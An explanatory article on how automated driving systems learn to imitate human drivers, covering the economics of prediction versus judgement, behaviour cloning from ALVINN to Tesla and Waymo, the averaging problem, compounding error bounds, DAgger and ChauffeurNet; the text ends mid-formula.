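# Teaching cars to drive by copying people: how systems learn to predict human driving decisions, and what that leaves out

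## Why driving is taught by example

An automated driving system turns data from a car's sensors into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. Its engineers can write the rules of driving into the software, or they can record people driving and train a statistical model to predict what the driver would do next. Many developers now rely on recordings, often adding some rules and other kinds of training. They do this mainly because they would otherwise have to write so many rules.

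A programmer can write a manageable list of rules for a warehouse vehicle, such as slowing down if an object approaches, because not much else happens in a warehouse. A city street has double-parked vans, wobbling cyclists and children chasing balls, sometimes all at once and in the rain. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) argued in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* that a car would need "an almost infinite number of if-then-else statements" to handle such conditions. According to these three University of Toronto economists, the solution was to have the machine answer one question instead: "What would a human driver do?" Engineers fitted cars with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), collected millions of miles of human driving, and linked the sensor readings at each moment to what the driver did with the wheel and the pedals.

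The idea of teaching cars to drive by example goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN system showed that a trained network could steer a car on public roads. *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017) dates the idea to the early 2000s. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), who credit Pomerleau in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at the chipmaker NVIDIA on about 72 hours of human driving, largely to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules.

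The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines*, a review of the economists' later book, objects that "What would a human do?" is too loose a question. The useful version would be what a human would do if a truck pulled out in front. In practice, a trained system does answer the more specific question, because it bases each prediction on the particular scene its sensors detect. But the reviewer is right that the answer can only be as good as the supply of recordings of trucks pulling out.

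Besides being numerous, rules for driving can be hard to write. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at the carmaker Tesla, gives the example of a car that must choose between driving through a puddle and crossing into an empty oncoming lane, Teslarati reports. A rule for this would have to weigh the splash against the risk of crossing the line, and few people could say how much weight they give each. Tesla once built its software from separate, largely hand-engineered parts, but gave that up because "codifying human values was really difficult", as Elluswamy said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

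### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb used driving to illustrate a claim about work. They argued that machine learning makes prediction cheap, and that cheap prediction makes human judgement more valuable, much as cheaper golf clubs raise the demand for golf balls. Prediction here means using available information to produce missing information. Judgement means working out what the possible results of an action are worth. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), they give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Knowing the chance of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they value staying dry or dislike carrying an umbrella.

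Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, make the distinction exact. A decision-maker picks an action x from a set X. The result depends also on a state of the world θ, which is uncertain: whether the pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, for instance. The payoff is u(x, θ). A prediction is a signal s that changes the probabilities of the states to F(θ | s), and the decision-maker looks for the action that achieves

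max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

that is, the highest payoff on average, given the signal. Textbooks take the function u as known. Agrawal and colleagues do not. In their model someone has to work out the payoff for each pairing of action and state, at a cost in time and effort, and that work is judgement. They assume that only people can do it.

Their own example is card fraud. A bank approves a purchase it knows is honest and refuses one it knows is fraudulent. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and by paying a thief. Similarly, if a car's software estimates a 5 per cent chance that a pedestrian will step out, someone still has to weigh a jolt to the passengers against an injury to the pedestrian to decide whether the car should brake.

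A small example with invented numbers shows how the model works. A car has stopped behind a delivery van. Waiting is worth 6 whatever happens. The van is equally likely to stay put or move off. In each case, passing it is worth either 10 or 0, and the two values are equally likely until someone has thought it through.

| What the decision-maker has | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prediction nor judgement | Passing is worth 5 on average, so the car waits | 6 |
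| A perfect forecast of the van | Passing is still worth 5 in either case, so the car waits | 6 |
| The payoffs, but no forecast | The car passes only if passing is best in both cases, one time in four | 7 |
| Both | The car passes whenever passing is best, half the time | 8 |

The forecast is worth nothing alone and adds 1 once someone has supplied the payoffs. Economists call two things complements when each raises the value of the other in this way. (The table leaves out the time that judging takes. In the full model that cost matters, and for some values prediction and judgement become substitutes.)

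### When the machine predicts the judgement

The driving example fits this model badly because the model's forecast is about the van. A system that copies human driving instead predicts what a driver would do, and the driver has already weighed the outcomes.

*Prediction Machines*, a book by economists, discusses teaching by example in a chapter called *Predicting Judgment*. New drivers soon learn to brake comfortably for their passengers, and engineers at Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, had to teach their vehicles to do the same. Driving involves thousands of such decisions, too many for anyone to code their judgement about each one. The alternative is to show the machine so many human choices that it learns to predict the judgement behind them.

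Readers objected in the comments on the 2016 article by Agrawal and colleagues. One asked why a program that can predict what people would agree on in an ethical question can't just adopt that answer, as the car does. Another argued that predicting the action replaces judgement, whereas predicting the state of the world leaves the choice open and makes judgement more useful.

For driving, the objection seems right. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb partly concede it in the article, where they allow that people will recast some judgement tasks as series of predictions. Six weeks later, their draft *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (30 December 2016) described how. Whenever a person overrides a machine because of some drawback it missed, the override becomes data. After enough overrides the machine can infer when that drawback arises, and prediction replaces judgement at the margin.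 The draft lists three obstacles. The first, which matters most on the road, is that some events are too rare to learn from. The others are that some people will withhold their data and that workers may sabotage the training of their own replacements, a motive a taxi driver might have but a commuter hardly would.

Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, argues that judgement is a different kind of problem from prediction, and that analysing big data cannot solve it. Prat's example is a university that can forecast applicants' grades quite well but still not know how far admitting people with high grades serves its long-term aims. The example shows that a good forecast of the wrong quantity doesn't help, but it leaves open whether a machine could learn to forecast what a thoughtful admissions officer would decide, which is closer to what a driving system does.

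Agrawal and colleagues, in a 2019 chapter, give a different explanation of why cars can drive themselves. In their account, the machine predicts the state of the road, and the rest is fairly simple because people know what a car should do in each state and can program it. This describes a car that recognises its surroundings by machine learning and then follows rules, close to the design that Tesla abandoned. They also speculate that machines will handle the common situations, where people know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody can work out the best action and a cautious default will do. People would handle the situations in between. In traffic, a common situation might be a red light, and one of the rarest might be an unrecognisable object in the lane. An ambulance coming up behind a car at a red light might fall in between. Training on human examples is an attempt to make machines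 able to handle these intermediate situations too.

Even where predicting human decisions succeeds, someone has to choose whose decisions to predict. Peter (2019), reviewing the book *Prediction Machines* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, suggests that machines could eventually automate most judgement by predicting what a person would say after analysing the situation carefully. Traffic recordings instead show what a driver did in half a second, perhaps while tired or speeding. The economists' December draft mentions that human judgement is biased, and leaves open whether machine prediction would correct the biases or make them worse.

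A system that learns from drivers can be judged both on how well it predicts what a human driver would do and on whether that is the right thing to do. A car could predict human decisions perfectly and still drive badly, for instance by rolling through stop signs as the drivers it learned from did.

### The basic terms

A *demonstration* is a recording of what a driver saw and did, such as a camera image of a left-hand bend stored with the steering angle the driver chose. Training produces a *policy*, a function that takes a new image and returns a steering angle or a planned path. *Imitation learning* is any method that trains a policy to act like the people in the demonstrations. A system is *end-to-end* if a single trained network turns sensor data into a driving path.

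*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test a policy by whether the policy's outputs affect what it observes next. In an *open-loop test* they do not, because engineers play back a recorded drive and compare the policy's output with what the driver did. If the driver braked for a pedestrian crossing the road and the policy would have kept its speed, the test counts an error, but the car in the recording still brakes.

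In a *closed-loop test*, the policy drives on a road or in simulation, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator that shifted each frame of recorded video to match where the network had steered the car. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted one intervention. They assumed each intervention would require six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in 600 seconds would make the car 90 per cent autonomous. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time.

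Some tests are only partly interactive. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes one in which the policy moves its own car through a simulation while all the other vehicles follow tracks recorded from real traffic. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind will not slow down in response.

A *reward* is a number that scores an outcome. An engineer might give 10 points for reaching the destination and take away 1,000 for hitting something. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. For example, a simulated car might try to merge onto a motorway thousands of times, with training making the actions that led to high scores more likely. This method needs no human demonstrations, but someone has to set the scores by hand, which is what the economists call judgement.

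### Supervised and driverless cars

Driving systems also differ in whether a person has to watch the road. Supervised driver assistance may steer, brake and change lanes through most of a city trip, but someone in the driver's seat must pay attention throughout and step in when it goes wrong. Tesla sells such a system as FSD (Supervised). It counts as Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, however capable it is, because the scale is based on how the person and the machine divide the work of driving.

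A driverless car, Level 4 on the same scale, needs nobody on board to watch or take over, though the operator usually limits the service to certain areas and conditions. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Waymo carries passengers this way in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin opened in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars. By early 2026, Elluswamy said the service ran without a safety driver, according to a profile accompanying the keynote *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

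A driverless car needs a better copy of human driving than a supervised car does. A supervising driver supplies the judgement that the policy lacks, and each time that driver grabs the wheel, the carmaker can record an override of the kind that the economists' December draft describes. A driverless car has no one in the seat to override the brakes and steering when the policy makes a poor prediction.

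A car that drives itself but hands over to a person in an emergency may be the worst of the three arrangements, though it looks like a sensible compromise. *Prediction Machines* illustrates the problem with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Peter replies that a car should never require a person to take over, since there is little reason to expect people to do better than software in a sudden emergency. This opinion has no data behind it, but Bojarski and colleagues allowed six seconds for a person to retake the wheel, re-centre the car and restart the system, which is longer than many emergencies last.

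## How a driving system is trained to copy people

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats driving like any other prediction task in machine learning. A network learns to predict what the driver did from what the driver could see.

Engineers first split the recorded drives into pairs. Each pair contains an observation, such as a camera image and the car's speed, and the action the driver took at that moment. At ten images a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 pairs. The engineers then choose a loss, a formula that measures how poorly a neural network's predicted action matches the driver's. A computer runs the observations through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. When further changes bring little improvement, the engineers install the network in a car, where it computes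 a new action for every new image.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the training step as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

where F is the network, θ stands for its weights and ℓ is the loss on a single pair. They point out two assumptions in this formula. One is that the driver was good at driving. The other is that the observation contains everything that explains the action, which is false whenever a driver turns left because home is to the left.

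*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) gives squared error as the usual loss when the action is a continuous number, such as a steering angle. The network outputs one angle, and the loss is the squared difference between that angle and the driver's, so a four-degree error produces 16 times the loss of a one-degree error. Over many similar scenes, the total loss is lowest when the network outputs the average of the drivers' angles.

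When the network chooses from a list of actions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, a form of negative log-likelihood. Here the network has to output a probability π(a | o) for every possible action, and training minimises

−Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

If the driver braked, the pair adds about 0.1 to the loss when the network gave braking a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gave braking 0.1. The total loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often drivers did each thing, so if 70 per cent of drivers brake in a certain kind of scene, the network should give braking 0.7.

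### ALVINN and NVIDIA's network

The first version of ALVINN learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, each paired with the correct steering, rather than from a human driver. A program drew the scenes because Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, judged it too laborious to photograph enough real roads.

The network's main input was a video image of 30 by 32 points, taken from the blue part of the colour signal because roads stood out best there. A laser range finder supplied another 8 by 32 points, and one further number indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 numbers fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering outputs, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. The vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van, steered in the direction of the most active output. It drove at half a metre per second, slower than walking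 pace, along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus.

By the following year the network was copying a person. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that it could learn from a human driver in under five minutes. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains the procedure. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the computer paired each camera image with the driver's steering direction. The computer also made 14 sideways-shifted copies of each image, to teach the network to return to the middle of the road. This version was smaller, with 960 inputs, five intermediate units and 30 outputs. The training target was a "hill" of activity across the outputs that peaked at the driver's direction and fell away on both sides, which Pomerleau treated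 as a probability distribution over steering directions. Afterwards the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not been trained on.

Bojarski and colleagues had far more data and computing power in 2016, but their network had a simpler output. It took in a colour image from one forward-facing camera and produced a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. They used 1/r because r is infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r is zero. It is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. The network had nine layers with about 250,000 adjustable weights. One layer adjusted the image values, five picked out visual patterns and three turned those patterns into steering. During training only, two extra cameras mounted to the left and right supplied images of how the road looks when the car drifts off-centre.

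The team trained the network to minimise the squared error in its steering commands. Nobody labelled roads or lane markings in the images, yet the early layers learned to respond to the outline of the road, even an unpaved one. Given a picture of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise. The car drove ten miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided motorway in New Jersey, without needing help with steering.

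ALVINN's row of outputs could have two peaks at once, one for each branch of a fork, but a single number can represent only one steering direction. The NVIDIA team avoided this problem by training only on stretches where the driver stayed in lane. As Codevilla and colleagues note, this meant a person had to handle lane changes and turns.

### The averaging problem

Suppose that a fallen branch lies in the middle of a wide lane. Half the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half pass it 1.5 metres to the right. If the network's planned position is y metres to the left of the branch, its average squared error is

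½(y − 1.5)² + ½(y + 1.5)² = y² + 2.25

The error is lowest at y = 0, where the car drives straight into the branch. Passing on the left, as half the drivers did, gives an error of 4.5, twice as high. The recordings are fine, and more of them would not help, because the error would still be lowest at the average of the two good paths.

A model of the whole distribution does better. It gives "left" and "right" a probability of one half each and "straight on" close to zero, which also minimises negative log-likelihood. Training with that loss only produces this result if the network's output can have two peaks. If the network can only describe a single bell curve, the best-fitting curve is again centred on the branch. Squared error has the same problem because it is equivalent to negative log-likelihood under the assumption that drivers' actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around one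 best action.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (KE:SAI, 2026), which describes an openly published driving network, reports that this problem occurs in practice. When the road forks, a network trained by regression (predicting one number or path, as with squared error) produces a path that runs between the lanes. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) adds that a real network sometimes picks one of the options instead of averaging them. That is safer, but the network then doesn't reproduce the other choice that drivers make.

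A system that keeps both options still has to choose one and stick to it. Codevilla and colleagues recount that ALVINN, which could represent both branches of a fork, tended to swing from one to the other as the car approached the fork.

### Four remedies

One remedy is to tell the network where the driver was going. Codevilla and colleagues added a command c to each pair, such as "turn right at the next intersection", so that the training step becomes

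minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

When the car is driving, a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command. Because a network can learn to ignore an extra input, the researchers also built a version with a separate final section for each command, and the command selects which one is used. They tested the method on a car in a simulated town and on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area. Both vehicles responded to commands while driving from camera images.

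Commands work for junctions, but someone has to label the recordings with them. They don't help with the fallen branch, because all the drivers there were going straight on and would get the same command. A network can also follow route guidance too closely. KE:SAI gave its network points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route, but its earlier research had found that networks steer towards such points even when they lie off the road. In the last stage of training, it therefore withheld all the points from three quarters of the examples, so that the network still had to steer by the road itself.

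Another remedy is to have the network predict several candidate paths, each with a probability. Mixture models do this by fitting several bell curves. For the branch, one curve would sit on the left and another on the right, each with a weight of one half. The designer usually has to choose the number of curves in advance.

Developers can also treat motion as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model treats text. They divide the possible movements into a fixed vocabulary of small steps, and the network predicts each step from the scene and the steps before it:

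π(a₁, …, a_T | o) = π(a₁ | o) × π(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × π(a_T | o, a₁, …, a_T₋₁)

At the branch, the first few steps might go left or right. If they go left, the likely next steps are those of a driver passing on the left, so the path stays consistent. Cutting each control into steps introduces some rounding. Machado and Antonelo also warn that it can separate movements that belong together, such as braking and turning into a bend.

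Diffusion models avoid the fixed vocabulary. During training, the computer takes the action or path a₀ that the driver chose and mixes it with random noise ε:

a_t = √ᾱ_t · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the driver's path is almost intact at low t and almost entirely noise at high t. The network takes the noisy path, the value of t and the scene as input, and learns to predict the noise. To drive, the car starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little at a time until a clean path remains. A different random start can lead to a different path.

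The loss here is again squared error, this time on the noise. It does no harm because the half-cleaned path is one of the network's inputs. Early on, when the path is mostly noise, the network's best estimate lies between the two sides of the branch. But the path soon ends up nearer one side by chance, and from then on the estimate is based on drivers who passed on that side.

Machado and Antonelo's method adds a squared-error term to diffusion training. On a test called Claw, in which several answers are right, it had 85 per cent less error than plain squared-error training but beat ordinary diffusion by only about 10 per cent, so diffusion itself accounts for nearly all the gain. They added the term because, in simulated city driving with no route given, ordinary diffusion could turn either way at a junction but drove inconsistently. Diffusion is also slower, because the network has to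 run several times for each action.

### What the companies copy and what they add

Tesla emphasizes imitation more than any other company in its public statements. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes one network that takes in video from seven or eight cameras, the planned route and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. By Elluswamy's count, 30 seconds of input come to about two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to two. Elluswamy wants the network to learn from human examples how to judge questions of degree, such as how early to brake for an obstacle. Braking too early slows the trip, braking too late makes it uncomfortable, and the right point changes with speed. Teslarati quotes Elluswamy as writing that "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value" from such examples.

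Imitation is only part of Tesla's training. In the February 2026 talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy described the correct action as the one that "the human took or whatever optimized the reward", and confirmed that Tesla's simulator gives rewards and penalties, including for collisions. The release notes for version 14.3 of FSD (Supervised), which Electrek reprinted in April 2026, list an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage first. TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* lists more of the notes, including extra rewards to improve how the car deals with small animals.

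Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with more parts: a Driver, a Simulator to train and test it in, and a Critic that evaluates its driving, all built on one large model. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows that this model takes in camera, lidar and radar data as well as text, and that its outputs include driving actions and predictions of what others on the road will do. *Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal summary of the 2025 post, adds that the cars run smaller models trained to reproduce the large one, and that a separate safety check, presumably not a learned one, vets the Driver's output.

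The system learns to drive from demonstrations of human driving. In the Waymo slides *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke sums up the first stage of training as "remember what the expert did and copy them". He warns that a model trained on an incomplete objective can behave badly or even dangerously, and proposes a further stage to align next-token prediction with human preferences. The slides describe research, and the software in Waymo's cars may differ.

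Waymo adds simulated driving to the demonstrations. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates camera and lidar data for situations such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and said the Driver had driven billions of miles in simulation. In August, Waymo (2026) explained that the simulated traffic reacts when the Driver swerves or brakes, which makes reinforcement learning possible.

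The same month, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He has a commercial reason to think so. But Tesla and Waymo disagree less about whether to learn from people than about what a driving system needs besides the network that learns from them.

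The British company Wayve sells driving software to carmakers and has used an end-to-end network since it was founded in 2017. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, describes the company as relying on synthetic data and world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop, in addition to recorded driving.

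NVIDIA now trains on far more than 72 hours of driving. KE:SAI reports that NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 model on 80,000 curated hours, probably picked from more than a million. NVIDIA released the finished network but not the data or the training recipe. KE:SAI's own network learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings and scored higher than Alpamayo 1 in a simulator called AlpaSim. Its training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, so the comparison may favor it. Still, the result suggests that training on about 44 times as much data doesn't guarantee better driving.

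### Choosing which driving to copy

Developers choose which driving examples to train on. Bojarski and colleagues told their drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual. They then included a higher proportion of curves in the training images than the drivers had recorded, because a network trained mostly on straight roads will tend to go straight. Codevilla and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples for each command.

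Tesla does this on a much larger scale. Elluswamy says its customers' cars could supply about 500 years of driving every day, but most of it is uneventful. Tesla therefore looks for interesting clips, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road. It finds them by using preset triggers, running small networks that spot particular scenes, and comparing what its model predicted with what happened. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said during a 2023 test drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*).

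The discussion so far mostly concerns which situations go into the training set. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for regulatory approval in Europe, also makes a claim about the drivers, describing a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It presents obeying traffic rules and keeping a safe distance as "natural emergent properties" of that learning.

Choosing situations and choosing conduct have different effects on what the network learns. Suppose that 10 per cent of drivers come to a full stop at a certain sign. If engineers collect ten times as many clips of the sign, the share stays at 10 per cent, and a network that predicts drivers well will still usually roll through. If they keep every full stop but only one in nine of the others, the share rises to half. In general, if w(o, a) is the chance that a clip gets through the filter and p(a | o) is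 what drivers really do, the network learns

π(a | o) ∝ p(a | o) · w(o, a)

When w depends only on the situation, it cancels out and the network copies the average driver, faults included. The network can copy good drivers only if the filter also depends on what the driver did. Musk said on the same drive that Tesla gave its system special training to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

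A filter of this kind assumes that someone can recognise good driving in a recording. That is probably easier than writing rules for it, just as a passenger can recognise a good driver without being able to teach driving. It still requires judgement in the economists' sense, but the filter's designer now exercises that judgement instead of the driver. For example, a filter that kept only trips without a collision or hard braking would keep a trip in which the driver looked at a phone without incident and discard one in which the driver braked hard for a child.

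Grading drivers by their record has a similar weakness. Someone who rarely brakes hard may be skilful, or may drive mostly on quiet roads. Tesla acknowledges in its submission that its fleet-wide studies cannot control for traffic density, weather or time of day when comparing FSD with manual driving. The same problem would apply to comparing one driver with another.

Selecting clips of rare events can also select bad driving. When a driver's action differs from the model's prediction, the clip may show a situation new to the model or a mistake by the driver. Pomerleau faced this problem with ALVINN, whose computer held only 200 training images at a time. For every 15 new images, it dropped the ten that the network already handled best, so that long straight stretches would not crowd out the curves. Dropping only those images would have filled the memory with the driver's steering mistakes,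 which the network could never learn to match, so the computer chose the other five to drop at random.

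## How small errors take the car outside its examples

A behaviour-cloned policy learns only from situations its drivers encountered, and good drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane. If the policy steers slightly too far right on a gentle bend, a second later the car may be 30 centimetres to the right of where any recorded driver was. The camera then shows the lane from an angle that the training images barely cover, so the policy's next steering angle is more likely to be wrong. If it is wrong, the car drifts further from the recorded positions and the policy's steering becomes even less reliable, a process researchers call compounding error.

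In most prediction tasks, a model's errors do not affect its later inputs. A network that misreads one X-ray does not change the next patient's X-ray, so its developers can assume that the images it receives in use will resemble those it trained on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this assumption fails in imitation learning, because the policy's actions influence what it observes next. The policy therefore causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

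### How bad it can get

Ross and Bagnell also proved a limit on the damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the average total cost of a drive, π is the policy and π* is the driver it copies. The drive has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy picks a different action from the driver's, averaged over the situations the driver meets.

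With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is five seconds of driving at 20 decisions a second, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if errors only added up. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10, a hundred times as much.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and never finds its way back after the first error. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The average cost is then

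εT + ε(1 − ε)(T − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1)

In the example this comes to about 4.9, roughly half of T²ε. T is squared because a longer drive gives the car more chances to make its first error and more time outside its training examples afterwards.

The cost reaches 10 only if the errors are concentrated at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could come from a 10 per cent chance of an error at the first step and no errors later. One drive in ten would then go wrong from the beginning, with a cost of 100, so the average cost across all drives would be 10.

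This bound covers the worst case, in which a car never recovers from a single wrong action, but a real car that is slightly off-centre can usually steer back. For longer drives the bound becomes uninformative. A minute at 20 decisions a second has 1,200 steps, so T²ε is 1,440, but the cost of 1,200 steps can't exceed 1,200.

Ross and colleagues therefore also give a bound that takes recovery into account. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert could always undo a mistake at a cost of three steps, the bound in the example would be 0.3. On a wide empty road u is small, but beside a cliff edge it could be as large as T, and the bound would again grow with the square of T. For this bound, ε must be the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which may be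 much higher if the policy has only seen good driving.

### Showing the network how to get back

Recording more driving down the middle of the lane adds few examples of returning to it. If drivers swerved on purpose to provide those examples, the network would start to copy the swerving, as Understanding AI explains in an article on training data. The recordings would also still miss many recoveries, since there are far more ways to drive badly than to drive well.

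Pomerleau's ALVINN worked around this problem in software. Its training program made 14 copies of a camera image, each shifted sideways to show roughly how the road would look if the van were off-centre. The driver's steering was wrong for these shifted views, so the program paired each one with steering that would bring the van back to the middle. This gave the network examples of how to correct mistakes without including the mistakes themselves.

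NVIDIA's two side cameras did the same job with real images. Kieto (2026) notes in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that the team also shifted and rotated views artificially to teach the network to recover. The network later drove well on real roads, but that alone doesn't show how much the extra views contributed.

Kieto describes another method, DART, as injecting noise into the expert's driving so that the recordings include recoveries. When random nudges turn the steering wheel, the driver has to keep correcting. Engineers can then leave out the nudges and train the network on the corrections.

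All these methods require someone to guess where the policy will go wrong. Sideways drift is easy to foresee, but it is harder to foresee that a policy will creep up behind a parked van and stop there.

### Letting the learner drive while an expert corrects it

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy make its own mistakes, so no one has to guess them in advance. First, an expert drives, and the computer trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert provides the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The computer adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the process. After several rounds, the collection includes the situations the policy tends to reach and the right response to each.

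The researchers proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the data collected. When the car can recover from its mistakes, this extra cost therefore grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than to its square.

DAgger was tested in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Five times a second, the policy set the steering to a weighted sum of the colour values in a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each lap gave about 1,000 training examples. Ordinary cloning did not improve with extra laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that gradually hands control from the expert to a mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell about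 twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The same paper's Super Mario Bros. example shows more clearly what cloning misses. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the demonstrations included no jumps from that position. With DAgger, Mario also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those positions and later policies learned to jump free.

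In the kart runs that the paper reports, the expert drove only the first lap and then labelled what the policy did. A popular account in Understanding AI, drawing on Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, instead describes Ross and the network randomly trading control, which DAgger also allows.

This is much harder to do on a public road, where someone would have to let a half-trained policy steer towards a cyclist to record the right response. The person would also have to name the right steering angle without feeling the car respond as they would in normal driving. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's safety drivers offered a close substitute. They let the software drive until it began to make a mistake, then took over, and engineers used their notes to identify which takeovers reflected a real error. The engineers could then train the policy to imitate what the driver did in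 the seconds after a takeover and to avoid what the software did in the seconds before.

Tesla's customers also take over, but for many reasons. Understanding AI gives a made-up example in which the average customer switches the system off once every ten miles for reasons unrelated to safety. If the software makes a mistake every mile, about 90 per cent of takeovers point to a real mistake, but if it makes one only every 1,000 miles, 99 per cent are false alarms. Nervous customers may also switch the system off before a difficult spot such as a crash site, and then the company records only how a person handled the spot. Finding useful corrections takes more work as the software improves, and this trend is hard to avoid.

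Takeovers also record fewer early corrections than DAgger does. In DAgger the expert labels every situation, including the small drifts, whereas a safety driver lets small drifts pass and steps in when the car is already in some trouble. The recordings therefore contain few of the corrections that would have prevented the trouble.

### ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, looked for a way to teach recovery without letting an unfinished policy drive. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving. Other software turned the sensor data into a drawing from above, showing lanes, traffic lights, the intended route and boxes for other road users. The network used this drawing instead of camera images to predict the car's path for the next two seconds.

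Even with this help, copying alone wasn't enough. On narrow streets, the car would get stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them when it could have edged past. The researchers attributed these failures mainly to errors that accumulated once the network was driving.

A drawing is much easier to alter than a camera image, so they altered stretches of recorded driving. They moved the car's position at the midpoint of a stretch by up to half a metre along each axis and turned its heading by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth path through the original start, the new midpoint and the original end, so that the car returns to its lane after the midpoint. They threw out paths that bent too sharply for a car, and gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to imitate the disturbance.

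Some altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers kept those on purpose. They had added penalties to the training loss, and the penalties needed something to work on. The one for collisions is

L = (1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

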